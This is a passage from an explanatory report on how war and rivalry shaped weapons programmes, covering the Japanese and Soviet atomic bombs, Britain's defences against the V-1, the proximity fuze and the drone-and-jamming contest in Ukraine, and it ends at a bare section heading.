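Japan had two small projects, one run for the army by Yoshio Nishina in Tokyo and one for the navy in Kyoto. Nishina's group tried to separate uranium by thermal diffusion until an American air raid in April 1945 burned down the building housing its apparatus. Japan was also short of uranium. A German submarine that was carrying uranium to Japan surrendered to American forces in the Atlantic that spring.

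Few records of Japan's wartime atomic programme survive. *The "Kuroda Papers"* (Rider, Hehl and Injerd, 2017) translates notes that cover just four project meetings between July 1943 and November 1944. The American writer Robert Wilcox claims that Japan tested a nuclear device in what is now North Korea on 12 August 1945, but the historian Walter Grunden questions this, according to History News Network. The claim is hard to believe because Japan had nothing like the uranium plants at Oak Ridge.

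### The Soviet Union was faster in peacetime

Soviet nuclear research stopped in 1941, when Germany invaded and most physicists moved to other war work. In April 1942 the physicist Georgii Flerov wrote to Stalin urging him to restart it. He had noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics and concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project. Soviet intelligence had meanwhile obtained the MAUD report. Stalin decided to go ahead and that October chose Igor Kurchatov to lead the work, according to The New York Review of Books' review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb.

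The Soviet project remained small, with about twenty physicists by the Nuclear Museum's count. Kurchatov had very little uranium, and Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw him, suspected that the British documents were a trick. According to the Carnegie Corporation (1995), Soviet leaders were well informed about the Manhattan Project but felt no urgency even as the Americans prepared their first test.

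After the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin immediately ordered a crash programme and told Kurchatov he could have whatever he asked for. Uranium came from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and new mines in Central Asia, where the state used prisoners as miners. Prisoners also put up the building for the plutonium reactor, which began running in June 1948. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a near copy of the American plutonium bomb, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*.

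Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and Soviet spy at Los Alamos, supplied the design for the first Soviet bomb. Kurchatov's team still had to check everything because it could not be sure his description was reliable. The National Security Archive estimates that espionage saved a year or two. Kurchatov also knew from August 1945 that a bomb would work, which American officials had not known when they approved the plants in 1942.

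The Soviet Union made slow progress on the bomb while German armies were deep inside its territory, but it had one four years after the war. The comparison is useful because the country, its leader and many of the scientists were the same in both periods. Holloway believes that Stalin didn't expect another war soon, but wanted the bomb because he feared that the United States would use its monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement.

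### When pressure worked

Wartime pressure seems to have sped up atomic programmes only when leaders believed that the bomb would be ready before the war was decided. They also needed spare factories and workers, a place to build that enemy bombers could not reach, and the will to keep paying. The United States had all of these. In 1941, British leaders believed the bomb would be ready in time, and Britain had the best calculations, but its industry was fully occupied and within range of German bombers. Its scientists eventually joined the American project.

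Germany had a good deal of industry in 1940, but its leaders did not think they needed a bomb. By the time they were desperate, they had neither the time nor a safe place to build one. Japan was under threat but lacked almost everything needed to build a bomb.

The Soviet economy was in ruins after 1945 and had nothing to spare, but Stalin diverted resources to the atomic programme anyway, causing great hardship for the people who had to do the work. Political backing may therefore matter more than spare capacity, at least once a country is no longer being bombed. There are too few cases to be sure, especially since Germany and Japan each lacked several of the relevant conditions at once.

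### Rivalry without a world war

Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947, after the US Congress had ended most nuclear cooperation, and tested it off Australia in October 1952. Rivalry also drove work on the hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atomic nuclei. President Truman ordered that work to continue in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test. American scientists exploded the first full-scale device in November 1952.

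The Soviet Union began its own hydrogen bomb project as soon as it had tested an atomic bomb, according to The New York Review of Books. This time spying was of little help. Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root* explains that Soviet agents had picked up some early American ideas but did not learn how to build the weapon. Zel'dovich's group produced a first design, but other physicists found that it would not work. Andrei Sakharov then proposed another, and a test in August 1953 released the equivalent of 400,000 tons of TNT. A bomb closer to the American design released four times as much in November 1955.

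The table measures each programme to its first test, because no country has used a hydrogen bomb in war.

| Programme | Decision or start | First test | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bomb | January 1942 | July 1945 | 42 |
| Soviet atomic bomb | August 1945 | August 1949 | 48 |
| British atomic bomb | January 1947 | October 1952 | 69 |
| American hydrogen bomb | January 1950 | November 1952 | 33 |
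| Soviet hydrogen bomb | August 1949 | August 1953 | 48 |

The United States developed the hydrogen bomb in less time than the atomic bomb. The Soviet atomic bomb took only six months longer than the American one, but without espionage it might have taken 60 to 72 months, about as long as the British bomb. A government that fears a rival can evidently move about as fast as one at war, which is one reason people compare these programmes with the AI rivalry between the United States and China.

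The comparison slightly overstates how quickly a bomb can be developed in peacetime. The later programmes inherited knowledge, trained people and sometimes factories from the Manhattan Project. The American device of 1952 was the size of a small building and unusable as a weapon, so 33 months understates the time needed to build a usable one. The Korean War also began in June 1950, after Truman's decision, so the American programme was not entirely a peacetime one. These programmes are good evidence that rivalry can speed up the development of a bomb once somebody has built the first one, but weaker evidence on whether rivalry alone would have produced the first.

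### If there had been no war

Historians who discuss this question tend to say what would not have happened by 1945, without naming a later date. For example, Wellerstein doubts that the Americans would have had a bomb by that summer without the British push. *Dawn of a Thousand Sun*, an academic essay, suggests that without Einstein's letter to Roosevelt there might have been no bomb, or none by mid-1945. Wellerstein disagrees. He thinks that something like the Uranium Committee might have started anyway, and that it is not clear the committee was necessary. Given this disagreement over one letter, historians are unlikely to agree on how the absence of a world war would have affected the bomb's development.

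A rough estimate has two parts:

date without the war = date of a peacetime decision + time to build

Judging by the Soviet and British programmes, a government would have needed four to six years to build a bomb after deciding to do so. A decision in 1945 would have produced one between 1949 and 1951, and a decision in 1955 would have produced one around 1960. Both dates are probably too early, because the Soviet and British scientists already knew that a bomb would work, which the first country to build one would not have known.

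Any date for a decision to build the bomb without the war is mostly guesswork. Armed forces had heard about fission before the war began. Fermi briefed American naval officers in March 1939, Harteck wrote to the German War Office in April, and a French team applied for a patent on a nuclear explosive in May. So some government might have paid for a bomb fairly soon if Hitler had stayed in power and kept rearming without going to war. In a calmer Europe, physicists might have spent years on reactors first. *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project*, a commentator's essay in Slow Boring, describes a hypothetical world like this, in which even commercial reactors arrive later than they did.

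Makhijani (2025) argues in *The Nuclear Road Not Taken* that a future without nuclear weapons was still possible until December 1944, when the Americans sped up their programme although they knew that Germany had no viable one. This seems too hopeful, since the Soviet Union already had a project and a spy at Los Alamos. But Soviet leaders did not treat the project as urgent until Hiroshima, so an American decision to stop could have delayed the Soviet bomb by years.

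Even people close to the work misjudged how long a bomb would take. In 1945 many Western politicians and officers expected the Soviet Union to need far longer than the four years it took. At Farm Hall, after the bombing of Hiroshima, Hahn said of the American bomb, "I didn't think it would be possible for another twenty years."

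## How Britain's defences caught up with the V-1

On the first full day of the V-1 attack, 15-16 June 1944, half of the flying bombs that crossed the English coast reached London. On 28 August, only four of the 97 that approached the country reached London. In the ten weeks between, the British changed their fighters, guns and radar and moved the whole line of guns, while the V-1 stayed almost the same.

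Roderic Hill commanded the fighters defending Britain and controlled the guns, searchlights and balloons. His *Air Operations by Air Defence of Great Britain and Fighter Command* (1948) gives the fullest account of what he planned and what went wrong. He is frank about the errors, though he was also defending a decision that had got him into trouble. The official history, Collier's *The Defence of the United Kingdom* (1957), adds evidence from the German side.

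### A plan for a higher-flying missile

When Hill began planning in December 1943, the Air Ministry could tell him only that the missiles would fly at between 250 and 420 miles an hour, at heights of 500 to 7,000 feet. When his staff pressed for more exact figures, the ministry gave 400 miles an hour and 7,500 feet, and later lowered its estimates to 330 miles an hour and 6,000 feet.

Hill reasoned that a pilotless aircraft was still an aircraft, so the usual defences might stop it. He wanted fighters to patrol the Channel and the coast, with a belt of anti-aircraft guns behind them on the North Downs, the hills south of London. A barrage of balloons holding up steel cables would stand behind the guns. Two committees looked for a radio or magnetic countermeasure but found nothing practical. The V-1 was not controlled by radio, and diverting it with a magnetic field would have needed far too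 much copper and electricity.

In February 1944 Hill and General Frederick Pile, who commanded the anti-aircraft guns, cut their plan from 528 heavy guns to 288 and from 804 light guns to 282. The armies preparing to invade Normandy also needed guns, and Allied bombing of the known launch sites seemed to make a smaller defence sufficient. The Germans then built simpler sites, which could launch far more V-1s than the plan allowed for.

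The forecast height was also wrong. The V-1s came over at 2,000 to 3,000 feet because the Germans had found flying them higher impractical. This was too high for the light guns and too low for the mobile heavy guns, because the V-1s crossed the gunners' view faster than they could aim by hand. Hill had warned in February that this was the worst possible height for the guns, but he had to plan on the ministry's figures.

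The gunners had also put their radar sets in hollows to protect them from German jamming, which never came. Allied bombers had destroyed most of the German transmitters before the Normandy landings, so the hollows only caused false echoes from the surrounding slopes. The precaution was reasonable in February, when nobody could yet be sure that the Germans would be unable to jam the radar.

The plan was faulty, but it still saved time. Hill's staff had calculated that putting the guns and balloons in place would take at least 18 days. Because the paperwork and transport were ready, the units finished almost all the work within five days of his order on 16 June.

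### Five weeks on the Downs

The Germans were soon sending about 100 V-1s a day towards London. Fighters brought down about 30 per cent of them, and the guns and balloons together only 8 to 10 per cent.

A fighter chasing a V-1, like the cheap interceptor drones Ukraine now uses against pilotless aircraft, had to be faster than its target. The V-1 flew at about 340 miles an hour at the coast and 400 over London, and only the newest British fighters were faster, by a small margin. Hill borrowed fast Mustang fighters from the force supporting the invasion. Mechanics removed armour and paint, polished the bare metal and adjusted the engines for a special fuel, which made some aircraft up to 30 miles an hour faster.

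A pilot over land still had only about five minutes to find a V-1 and shoot it down before it reached the gun belt. If he fired from closer than 200 yards, the explosion could destroy his own aircraft. Such explosions killed six airmen in the first six weeks. Some pilots preferred to fly alongside, put a wing under the V-1's wing and tip it over.

At the same time, Pile moved the radar sets to higher ground and began replacing mobile guns with static ones, whose electric motors turned them faster and more smoothly. Static guns normally needed concrete foundations, so army engineers designed a portable platform for them.

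In late June two long-awaited devices began to arrive from the United States. The predictor calculated where to aim, and the SCR-584 radar followed a target automatically once its crew had found it. Pile reported in his despatch (The London Gazette, 1947) that this automatic tracking was first used in action against the V-1. At first there were few sets and few people trained to use them.

The fighters and guns also got in each other's way. In very good weather the gunners held their fire, and in bad weather the fighters stayed out. In middling weather a fighter could chase a V-1 into the gun belt, and the gunners had to stop shooting when they saw the fighter. At six miles a minute, pilots often crossed the boundary without noticing and gunners often fired on them by mistake, and each side blamed the other. Gunners under orders to hold their fire could not practise while fighters were overhead.

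Between 6 and 13 July the defences brought down 57 per cent of the V-1s they observed, up from 41 per cent the week before. But the weather was good that week and the attack was lighter, probably because British bombers had hit an underground storage depot at Saint-Leu-d'Esserent on the night of 7 July. Launches fell from about 100 a day to fewer than 70 for ten days.

The depot raid was one of the few bombing attacks that clearly helped. Allied aircraft dropped about 74,000 tons of bombs on flying-bomb targets between mid-June and the beginning of September, much of it on launch sites, but the Germans always had more working sites than missiles to fire from them. Collier concludes that the defences beat the V-1 and that the bombing achieved little for the effort.

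Hill believed his system could not get much better. By 15 July the V-1s had killed about 3,000 people, roughly half of the 6,184 they would kill in Britain. Hill thought "an intermittent drizzle of malignant robots" was harder to bear than the heavier bombing of 1940.

### The decision to move the guns

On 10 July Hill decided to ban fighters from the gun belt altogether. Pile pointed out that the guns still on the coast should then join the others on the Downs. Hill asked Geoffrey Ambler, an air commodore on his staff, to explain the new rule to the pilots. Alexander recounts in *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill* that Ambler was a reserve officer who ran his family's textile mill in peacetime. While writing the explanation, Ambler became convinced that all the guns should move to the coast instead.

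There the gunners would have a clear view, and their radar would pick up fewer echoes from the ground. Most of the V-1s they hit would fall into the sea. They could also fire shells with proximity fuzes, whose small radio sets detonate the shells near the target. These were too dangerous to use over land, because a shell that missed might not destroy itself before it came down among houses.

The drawback of a gun belt on the coast was that it would split the fighters' operating area in two. Fighters had until then brought down 883 of the 1,192 V-1s destroyed, or 74 per cent, so Hill was proposing to hamper his most effective weapon for the benefit of the weakest one.

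Ambler took his argument to Hill on the morning of 13 July. Robert Watson-Watt, a pioneer of radar, had independently reached the same conclusion. Hill met Pile late that afternoon and ordered the move before the meeting ended. He did not consult his superiors, because workers were already building permanent gun positions on the Downs and in another week it would have been too late.

The move involved 23,000 men and women and about 60,000 tons of stores and ammunition. They laid 3,000 miles of telephone cable. The heavy guns were in action on the coast by dawn on 17 July, and the light guns joined them two days later.

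The Air Staff told Hill that he should have asked first and would be held responsible for the result. By Alexander's account, they suspected that he had given in to pressure from Duncan Sandys, Winston Churchill's son-in-law, who chaired the government's committee on the V-weapons. Accounts also differ on who first thought of the move. Pile later recalled that his headquarters had already discussed a similar plan but doubted that Hill would agree. Several people seem to have had the same idea within weeks, which suggests that the faults of the old position were by then fairly obvious. The harder task was to carry out the move before the guns were permanently installed.

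### Counting the V-1s that got through

Hill expected the fighters to do worse at first, and they did. The guns and balloons improved, but not enough to make up for the fighters' poorer results. In the six days after the move, 204 of the 473 V-1s that came within reach of the defences got to London. But on 20-21 July the guns brought down 23 V-1s, the fighters 19 and the balloons 17, and the guns and fighters shared one more, a result that would have been hard to imagine a week earlier.

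The share reaching London on three occasions was:

15-16 June: 73 ÷ 144 = 51 per cent

Six days from 17 July: 204 ÷ 473 = 43 per cent

28 August: 4 ÷ 97 = 4 per cent

These percentages are not strictly comparable. The 144 are V-1s that crossed the coast, whereas the other two totals include some that fighters or guns shot down over the sea. For 15-16 June, Collier also gives 155 observed and 244 launched at London, which would make the share 47 or 30 per cent. For 28 August, a wartime newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, gives 101 V-1s launched and 97 brought down, or 96 per cent. Hill gives 97 as the number approaching, of which 90, or 93 per cent, were brought down.

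That day was also exceptional. The defences intercepted 50 per cent of the V-1s observed in the first week after the move, 74 per cent in the third week of August, 62 per cent the week after, and 83 per cent in the last few days of the main attack.

Collier's totals for whole periods, all counted as shares of V-1s observed, are a better guide than any single day.

| Period | Observed | Brought down by fighters | By guns | By balloons | Reached London |
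|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June-15 July 1944 | 2,934 | 924 (31.5%) | 261 (8.9%) | 55 (1.9%) | 1,270 (43.3%) |
| 16 July-5 September 1944 | 3,791 | 847 (22.3%) | 1,198 (31.6%) | 176 (4.7%) | 1,070 (28.2%) |
| 16 September 1944-14 January 1945 | 638 | 71 (11.1%) | 331 (51.9%) | 0 | 66 (10.3%) |
| 3-29 March 1945 | 125 | 4 (3.2%) | 87 (69.6%) | 0 | 13 (10.4%) |

The share of observed V-1s brought down by guns rose by a factor of about three and a half between the first two periods, while the fighters' share fell by almost a third. The balloons' share was small because they were the last line of defence and most V-1s never reached them. They brought down nearly 15 per cent of the V-1s that entered the balloon barrage, according to Papers Past's *Flying Bomb Attacks*, a 1944 report of a statement by Sandys.

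How long Britain took to adapt depends on the measure of success. By late July, about six weeks after the first attack on 13 June, little more than a quarter of the V-1s observed were reaching London. After nine or ten weeks, the defences were bringing down three in four. Either period was short by the standards of the time, considering that the V-1 had taken two years to develop.

### Equipment, position and practice

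Collier thinks moving the guns to the coast contributed more to the victory than anything else. The guns' weekly results give some idea of how much was due to the new position and how much to better equipment and practice.

Before the guns moved to the coast, they were destroying about 10 per cent of the V-1s they engaged, according to Alexander's figures. They destroyed 17 per cent in their first week there, and 24, 27, 40, 55, 60 and 74 per cent in the following weeks.

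The rise from 10 to 17 per cent is the best available measure of the new position's effect, since the gunners were the same as the week before and had much the same guns and radar. But they could now fire proximity fuzes and had just spent several days moving instead of training, so the rise doesn't isolate that effect.

The later rise, from 17 to 74 per cent, came after the guns had moved, so the new position alone cannot explain it. Equipment was arriving throughout this period. Pile had 32 static guns in place in mid-July and 379 by mid-August. Heavy guns on the south coast also increased from 412 to about 590 in the month after the move. More of the new radar sets and predictors came into use, and Alexander cites an estimate that the proximity fuze was seven times as lethal against a V-1 as the fuze it replaced.

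The gunners were also getting better. On the coast they could train whenever there was nothing to shoot at. Their batteries were now close to the fighter airfields, so Hill told the airfield commanders to take their complaints, and any shell fragments they had collected, to the nearest battery commander. He says the quarrels between the airfields and the batteries stopped almost at once.

Neither Hill nor Collier gives weekly figures for how many shells had the new fuze or how many batteries had the new radar, so it is impossible to tell how much of the later improvement came from equipment and how much from practice. Hill's superior, Trafford Leigh-Mallory, had suggested trying the move on a short stretch of coast first. Hill refused for good reasons, but a trial would have shown how two groups of guns with the same equipment performed in different places.

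Collier's judgement seems right, mainly because the other improvements depended on the move. If Hill had left the guns where they were, the gunners could not have safely fired the new fuze over the Downs, and the radar would have kept picking up echoes from the hills. Much of the new equipment would have been of limited use, though the move would also have achieved much less without it.

### Four years of work on a fuze

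Before the proximity fuze, gunners had to set each anti-aircraft shell to explode after a certain time. If they misjudged the distance, a perfectly aimed shell could burst too early or too late. *APL and the VT Fuze*, a history by the Johns Hopkins laboratory that developed the American proximity fuze, describes how it worked. A small radio in the shell continuously sent out waves, and an aircraft reflected some of them. As the shell got closer, the reflected waves grew stronger and combined with the outgoing ones to produce a ripple in the signal. At about 70 feet, the ripple was strong enough to trip an electronic switch and set off the shell.

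Vannevar Bush's research committee, the forerunner of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, started the proximity fuze project in August 1940 under the physicist Merle Tuve. Tuve's team investigated fuzes that would sense an aircraft by light, sound or radio, and chose radio as the most promising for anti-aircraft shells.

The hardest requirement was for glass vacuum tubes to survive the shock of a gun firing. Tuve set five companies to work on them between 1940 and 1942. All five produced tubes that worked, but one company could make them only in a laboratory and another could never make more than 20,000 a day. A third eventually made 260,000 a day. Parallel development, also used in the atomic programme, helped here because nobody could tell in advance which tube would suit mass production.

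A complete fuze worked in a test firing in September 1941. Carnegie Science's *Developing the Proximity Fuze* dates the trials over Chesapeake Bay to August 1942. On the first day, the warship USS Cleveland destroyed all three of its target drones. Production began that autumn. On 5 January 1943 the cruiser USS Helena shot down a Japanese aircraft in the Pacific with five of the new shells. This was the fuze's first success in combat, nearly 29 months after the project started.

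The first fuzes had gone to ships in the Pacific because the American and British chiefs of staff did not want an enemy to find an unexploded shell and copy it. In southern England, unexploded shells would have landed on British soil, so the obstacle to using the fuzes there was the risk to civilians.

American factories had made about 1.3 million fuzes by the end of 1943, but only 126,000 of them were for the army. They made another 8.3 million in 1944. The supply of fuzes for London's defence that summer therefore depended on an industry that had taken years to build.

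Tuve began work 22 months before the Luftwaffe approved the V-1, so the fuze was not a response to it. The Americans wanted the fuze for shooting down ordinary aircraft. Most of what Hill used in 1944, including the fighters, had also been developed for that purpose. He adapted quickly because he was rearranging equipment that other people had spent several years developing. An enemy's new weapon can force a change of tactics within weeks, but the V-1 did not prompt the development of the new devices used against it.

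The timing of the attack also helped the defences. If the Germans had opened fire in December 1943, as they had planned, Pile would not have had the SCR-584 and would have had far fewer fuzes. Sandys argued after the main attack that winter weather would also have grounded the fighters and balloons for days at a time. He was probably right that the defences would have done worse, though few of the V-1s available that December would have reached London anyway.

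### Why the V-1 did not improve

The Germans did little to counter the changes in Britain's defences. They saved their heaviest attacks for bad weather and later launched from new directions, but the V-1 kept flying at much the same height and speed.

The German high command left the V-1 slow partly because it mistakenly believed that a slower missile encouraged the British to keep guns and fighters at home instead of sending them to Normandy. Fritz Gosslau, the Argus engineer who had helped to design the V-1, gave Collier this explanation, and said that the missile flew more slowly than intended because of a fault that would have been fairly easy to correct. This is one engineer's account, and Collier adds that others on the German side would have liked more speed.

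The Germans also had trouble finding out how well the V-1 was working. Hill thought that, at least by the autumn, they did not know how few were reaching London. The missile had no crew to report back, and Allied fighters kept German reconnaissance aircraft away. Hill attributed much of his success to this control of the air, which let him move the gun belt, an enormous target, in daylight with almost no interference. Without good reports from London, German engineers had little information to help them improve the missile, even if the high command had wanted a better one.

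The Americans copied the V-1 faster than the Germans improved it. According to *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile*, American engineers used wreckage from Britain to copy the V-1's pulsejet engine and had it running in July 1944, within weeks of the first attacks on London. Their own cancelled flying bomb had lacked this kind of engine. They launched a complete copy of the V-1, the JB-2, in Florida that October. American industry built nearly 1,400 JB-2s before the programme ended, but the United States never used one in combat.

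An inventor's lead can be short when the weapon is simple. Schmidt and Argus had spent years making the pulsejet work, but the Americans needed only a few weeks because they had one to copy. Their samples came from V-1s the Germans had fired, so this is another way a war can bring a weapon to a country sooner.

### After the launch sites fell

The main V-1 attack ended when Allied troops overran the launch area in northern France. The last V-1s from there took off in the early hours of 1 September. By then the defences were close to defeating the attack, but a few V-1s were still getting through.

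German bombers had been launching some V-1s from the air since early July. From mid-September the bombers flew from bases in Germany, crossing the North Sea low and at night. Hill and Pile had to extend the gun defences around the Thames Estuary and up the east coast to Great Yarmouth, and by mid-October they had 1,107 guns there.

The new attacks brought back some of the old problems. The V-1s often came in at only 1,000 feet, and gunners could not fire as freely because Allied bombers were using nearby airfields. The defences still did well. The Germans launched about 1,200 V-1s from aircraft over four months, and 66 reached London. The launching units lost 77 aircraft during the campaign, many probably in accidents.

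On 24 December about 50 bombers flew around the defences and launched V-1s at Manchester from off the Yorkshire and Lincolnshire coasts. Thirty V-1s crossed the coast, and the defences shot down none of them. Only one reached Manchester, but the attack killed 37 people. Hill moved guns north within hours. He admitted that further attacks from unexpected directions would each have had some success before the guns could follow. But the Germans were running short of fuel and did not try again. The last air-launched V-1 fell on 14 January 1945.

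In March the Germans fired a longer-range version from ramps in the Netherlands. The defences were ready, and 13 of the 125 observed reached London. In the final attacks, on 28 and 29 March, the defences shot down 20 of 21. The last one came down at Datchworth, a village 25 miles from London Bridge.

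## How drones and jamming answered each other in Ukraine

Whereas the V-1 barely changed while Britain improved its defences, both sides in Ukraine have kept changing their drones and countermeasures since 2022. Much of this contest is electronic warfare, the struggle over the radio signals that armies use for control, navigation and detection. An ordinary FPV drone depends on a radio link almost until it hits, so jamming that link is often the cheapest way to stop it.

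### What a jammer attacks

A drone may rely on three kinds of radio signal. The control link carries the pilot's commands to the drone, the video link carries the camera's picture back, and satellite navigation gives the drone its position.

Jamming the control link means drowning out the pilot's commands at the drone. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance they travel, so a jammer's position matters as well as its power. In open air, with simple antennas:

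jamming ÷ commands, at the drone = (jammer's power ÷ pilot's power) × (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²

If both transmitters are equally powerful and the drone is 5 kilometres from its pilot but half a kilometre from the jammer, the jamming that reaches it is 10², or 100, times as strong as the commands. An attack drone flies away from its pilot and towards whatever the jammer is protecting, so the jammer's advantage grows as the drone approaches. The control links that most drones use are also weak by design, according to *Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, 2026).

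The video link runs from the drone to the pilot, so a jammer has to overpower the signal at the pilot's receiver. Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war* describes this as blinding the pilot, whose screen fills with static. Most FPV drones still send analogue video, which is easy to detect and overpower. Digital video resists jamming better, but it costs more and reaches the pilot later, and a delay of 100 milliseconds instead of 20 can make the pilot miss.

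Signals from navigation satellites are very weak by the time they reach the ground, which makes them easy to jam. Small FPV drones often don't need these signals because their pilots know the area. Long-range drones and guided shells are more vulnerable to jamming. Schwennesen and his co-authors report that jamming along the front defeated American GPS-guided Excalibur shells.

Spoofing means sending a false signal that a receiver accepts as genuine. A false navigation signal makes a drone miscalculate its position, and a false command can make it crash. Spoofing is harder than jamming because the signal has to match the format the receiver expects. Encryption makes false commands much harder to send, but it doesn't stop jamming by itself.

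### From hobby drones to cables

Many of the dates below are approximate, because several of these moves began as small experiments.

| Date | Move | First mover | Problem it solved | New weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Commercial camera drones in large numbers | Ukraine, which already used them | Cheap reconnaissance | Unprotected radio links |
| June 2022 | FPV attack drones | Ukraine | A cheap weapon that a pilot can steer | Needs control and video almost until impact |
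| By 2023 | Portable jammers | Russia, on a large scale | Protection for trenches and vehicles | Reveal their position; disrupt friendly drones |
| 2023-25 | New radio frequencies | Both | Avoiding existing jammers | The enemy can follow |
| Spring 2024 | Jam-resistant control links | Ukraine | Loss of control near jammers | Video still exposed |
| March 2024 | Fibre-optic drones in combat | Russia | No radio link to jam | Heavy cable of limited length |
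| By spring 2025 | Nets over roads | Unclear; both used them | Stopping drones that ignore jamming | Pilots find gaps |
| 2023-25 | Better anti-jamming antennas on long-range drones | Russia | Satellite navigation under jamming | Enough jammers can still overwhelm them |
| October 2026 | Navigation by stored images | Russia | No need for satellite signals | Needs a view of recognisable ground |

Before 2022 the Russian army relied on large jammers mounted on vehicles. Their strong signals make them easy targets, Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian drones at the American research organisation CNA, said at an event transcribed in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025). Russia turned to jammers that soldiers could carry or set up in a trench, a kind of electronic warfare that Bendett says barely existed before the invasion. Until 2024 these jammers brought down large numbers of Ukrainian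 FPV drones.

Small jammers still give away their position, and some drones home in on the signal. The jammers can also disable drones on their own side. Units in the same area often do not coordinate who switches on a jammer and when, according to The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia’s fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025).

The simplest way to counter a jammer is to change frequency. According to Molloy, FPV drones mainly used two frequency bands in 2023, but by 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. A jammer that spreads the same power over ten times as wide a range puts only a tenth as much into each part of it. Armies therefore needed many more jammers, and Molloy finds they still do not have enough to cover the whole range along the front.

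In the spring of 2024 Ukrainian programmers adapted free hobby software into a control system called MILELRS, which encrypts the pilot's commands and can change channels when it detects interference. Soldiers could load it onto the cheap civilian parts they already had. Ukrainian drones stopped crashing near Russian jammers, and Russia switched to jamming the video link. Ukraine has partly countered this by moving video to less obvious frequencies and using other drones as relays, though Schwennesen and colleagues say the problem persists. The Russians have since recovered the MILELRS software and are trying to use it.

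### Drones on a cable

A fibre-optic drone receives commands and sends back video through a cable thinner than fishing line, which it unreels as it flies. The picture is clearer than over radio, and the drone can fly into cellars or behind hills where a radio signal would fail. Because it has no radio link, detectors that pick up drones' radio signals cannot warn of it.

Accounts differ on when fibre-optic drones first appeared. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company built one in 2022, but that 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. At that price, a 10-kilometre cable would have cost $20,000, for a drone worth a few hundred dollars. UNITED24 Media also mentions sporadic use in 2022. On 7 March 2024 the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov documented a Russian fibre-optic drone at the front, and Ukrainians copied it within a week. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine scrambles to counter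 new Russian fiber optic drone threat* (2024) gives 13 August 2024 as the first combat use of the Prince Vandal, the first model that Russia deployed at scale. These dates are consistent if the Ukrainians built an early prototype and the Russians were the first to use such drones in quantity.

The cable brought new problems. The spool is heavy, so the drone needs a bigger frame and battery, which makes it slower and easier to shoot down. In woods the pilot has to fly slowly to avoid snagging the cable. Used cables also shine in the sun and can lead the enemy back to the launch site. The head of the company that makes the Prince Vandal, who had an incentive to understate failures, said the cable broke in one or two of every ten launches.

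Range has increased quickly. In the spring of 2025 most of one Ukrainian team's spools held 10 kilometres of cable. By January 2026 both sides' drones typically reached 15 to 25 kilometres, and Molloy cites later reports of 40 to 50, with Russia trying for 65. Safronov (2026) reports in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km* that a Chinese company was selling 100-kilometre reels in Russia in November 2026. That does not prove that a drone can carry both that much cable and a useful warhead.

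Radio-controlled drones did not become obsolete. Both sides use fibre-optic drones to destroy jammers, which clears the way for cheaper radio-controlled ones.

Jamming cannot stop a drone on a cable, so soldiers have to stop it physically. One soldier told Molloy that demand for hunting shotguns was huge, because hitting a small drone at 300 metres with a rifle is nearly impossible. By the spring of 2025 both sides were hanging long tunnels of netting over supply roads, and Russian pilots were flying drones under some of them. Ukraine has also begun using a fence-like device, described in Chapple's *'Smart Barbed Wire'*, that snags and cuts the cables, but only those that happen to cross it.

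### Keeping a satellite signal

The Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed, flies much too far for a cable. It steers by satellite, so Russia has worked on making its receivers harder to jam. Its antenna has several elements, and by comparing what each one picks up it can cancel signals coming from particular directions. As CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* explains:

directions of interference it can resist = number of elements − 1

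An antenna with four elements can cope with three jammers, and one with eight can cope with seven. The larger antennas have therefore forced Ukraine to use more jammers, spread across different places.

Drones can instead navigate without satellites. In October 2026 Beskrestnov, by then a government adviser, warned that Gerans were navigating by stored images of the terrain (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). Some Ukrainian developers use radio beacons on the ground instead. Beyond 10 kilometres, positions from these beacons are usually accurate only to within tens of metres, so Ukrainian engineers combine several imperfect methods on the same drone.

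### A jamming unit near Belarus

In October 2026 journalists visited a Ukrainian unit that jams Russian drones on their way to Kyiv. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes an antenna system, Octave, near the Belarusian border. The system belongs to the 112th Territorial Defence Brigade, and the officer in charge uses the call sign Secret.

Secret compares a drone's radio signal to a song playing from a speaker. The crudest way to jam it is to play something louder. A listener might still make out the words, so the unit can also transmit a signal that resembles the original, like a second rapper performing at the same speed. It also sends false commands that appear to come from the Russian operator. For a time, it used a reconnect command that made a drone drop its original connection, fail to make a new one and fall to the ground.

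Jammed drones behaved differently depending on their programming. Some kept going, while others turned back towards the last place where they had a good signal, then came forward again when the jamming stopped. By switching the jammer on and off, the unit could keep a drone that turned back circling until it ran out of fuel.

Secret also showed the journalists maps of Russian drone flight paths before and after his unit installed the system. Afterwards, the drones flew around its position. He said the Russians had not expected to lose control of them. Detours use fuel and shorten a drone's reach, so the system helped even when no drones crashed.

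The damage the system prevented is harder to estimate. The maps come from the unit itself, and a drone that avoids one antenna may reach its target by another route. Jamming is also only one part of Kyiv's defences. While the journalists were there, the air force shot down a drone within earshot of the antenna.

The maps show that Russia could adapt without new equipment, by changing its routes to avoid the antenna. The reconnection trick worked only for a time, which suggests that Russia fixed that weakness too. Jamming over Kyiv now blocks drones that rely on satellites or radio, but autonomous ones still hit the city, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*.

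### When one side fell behind

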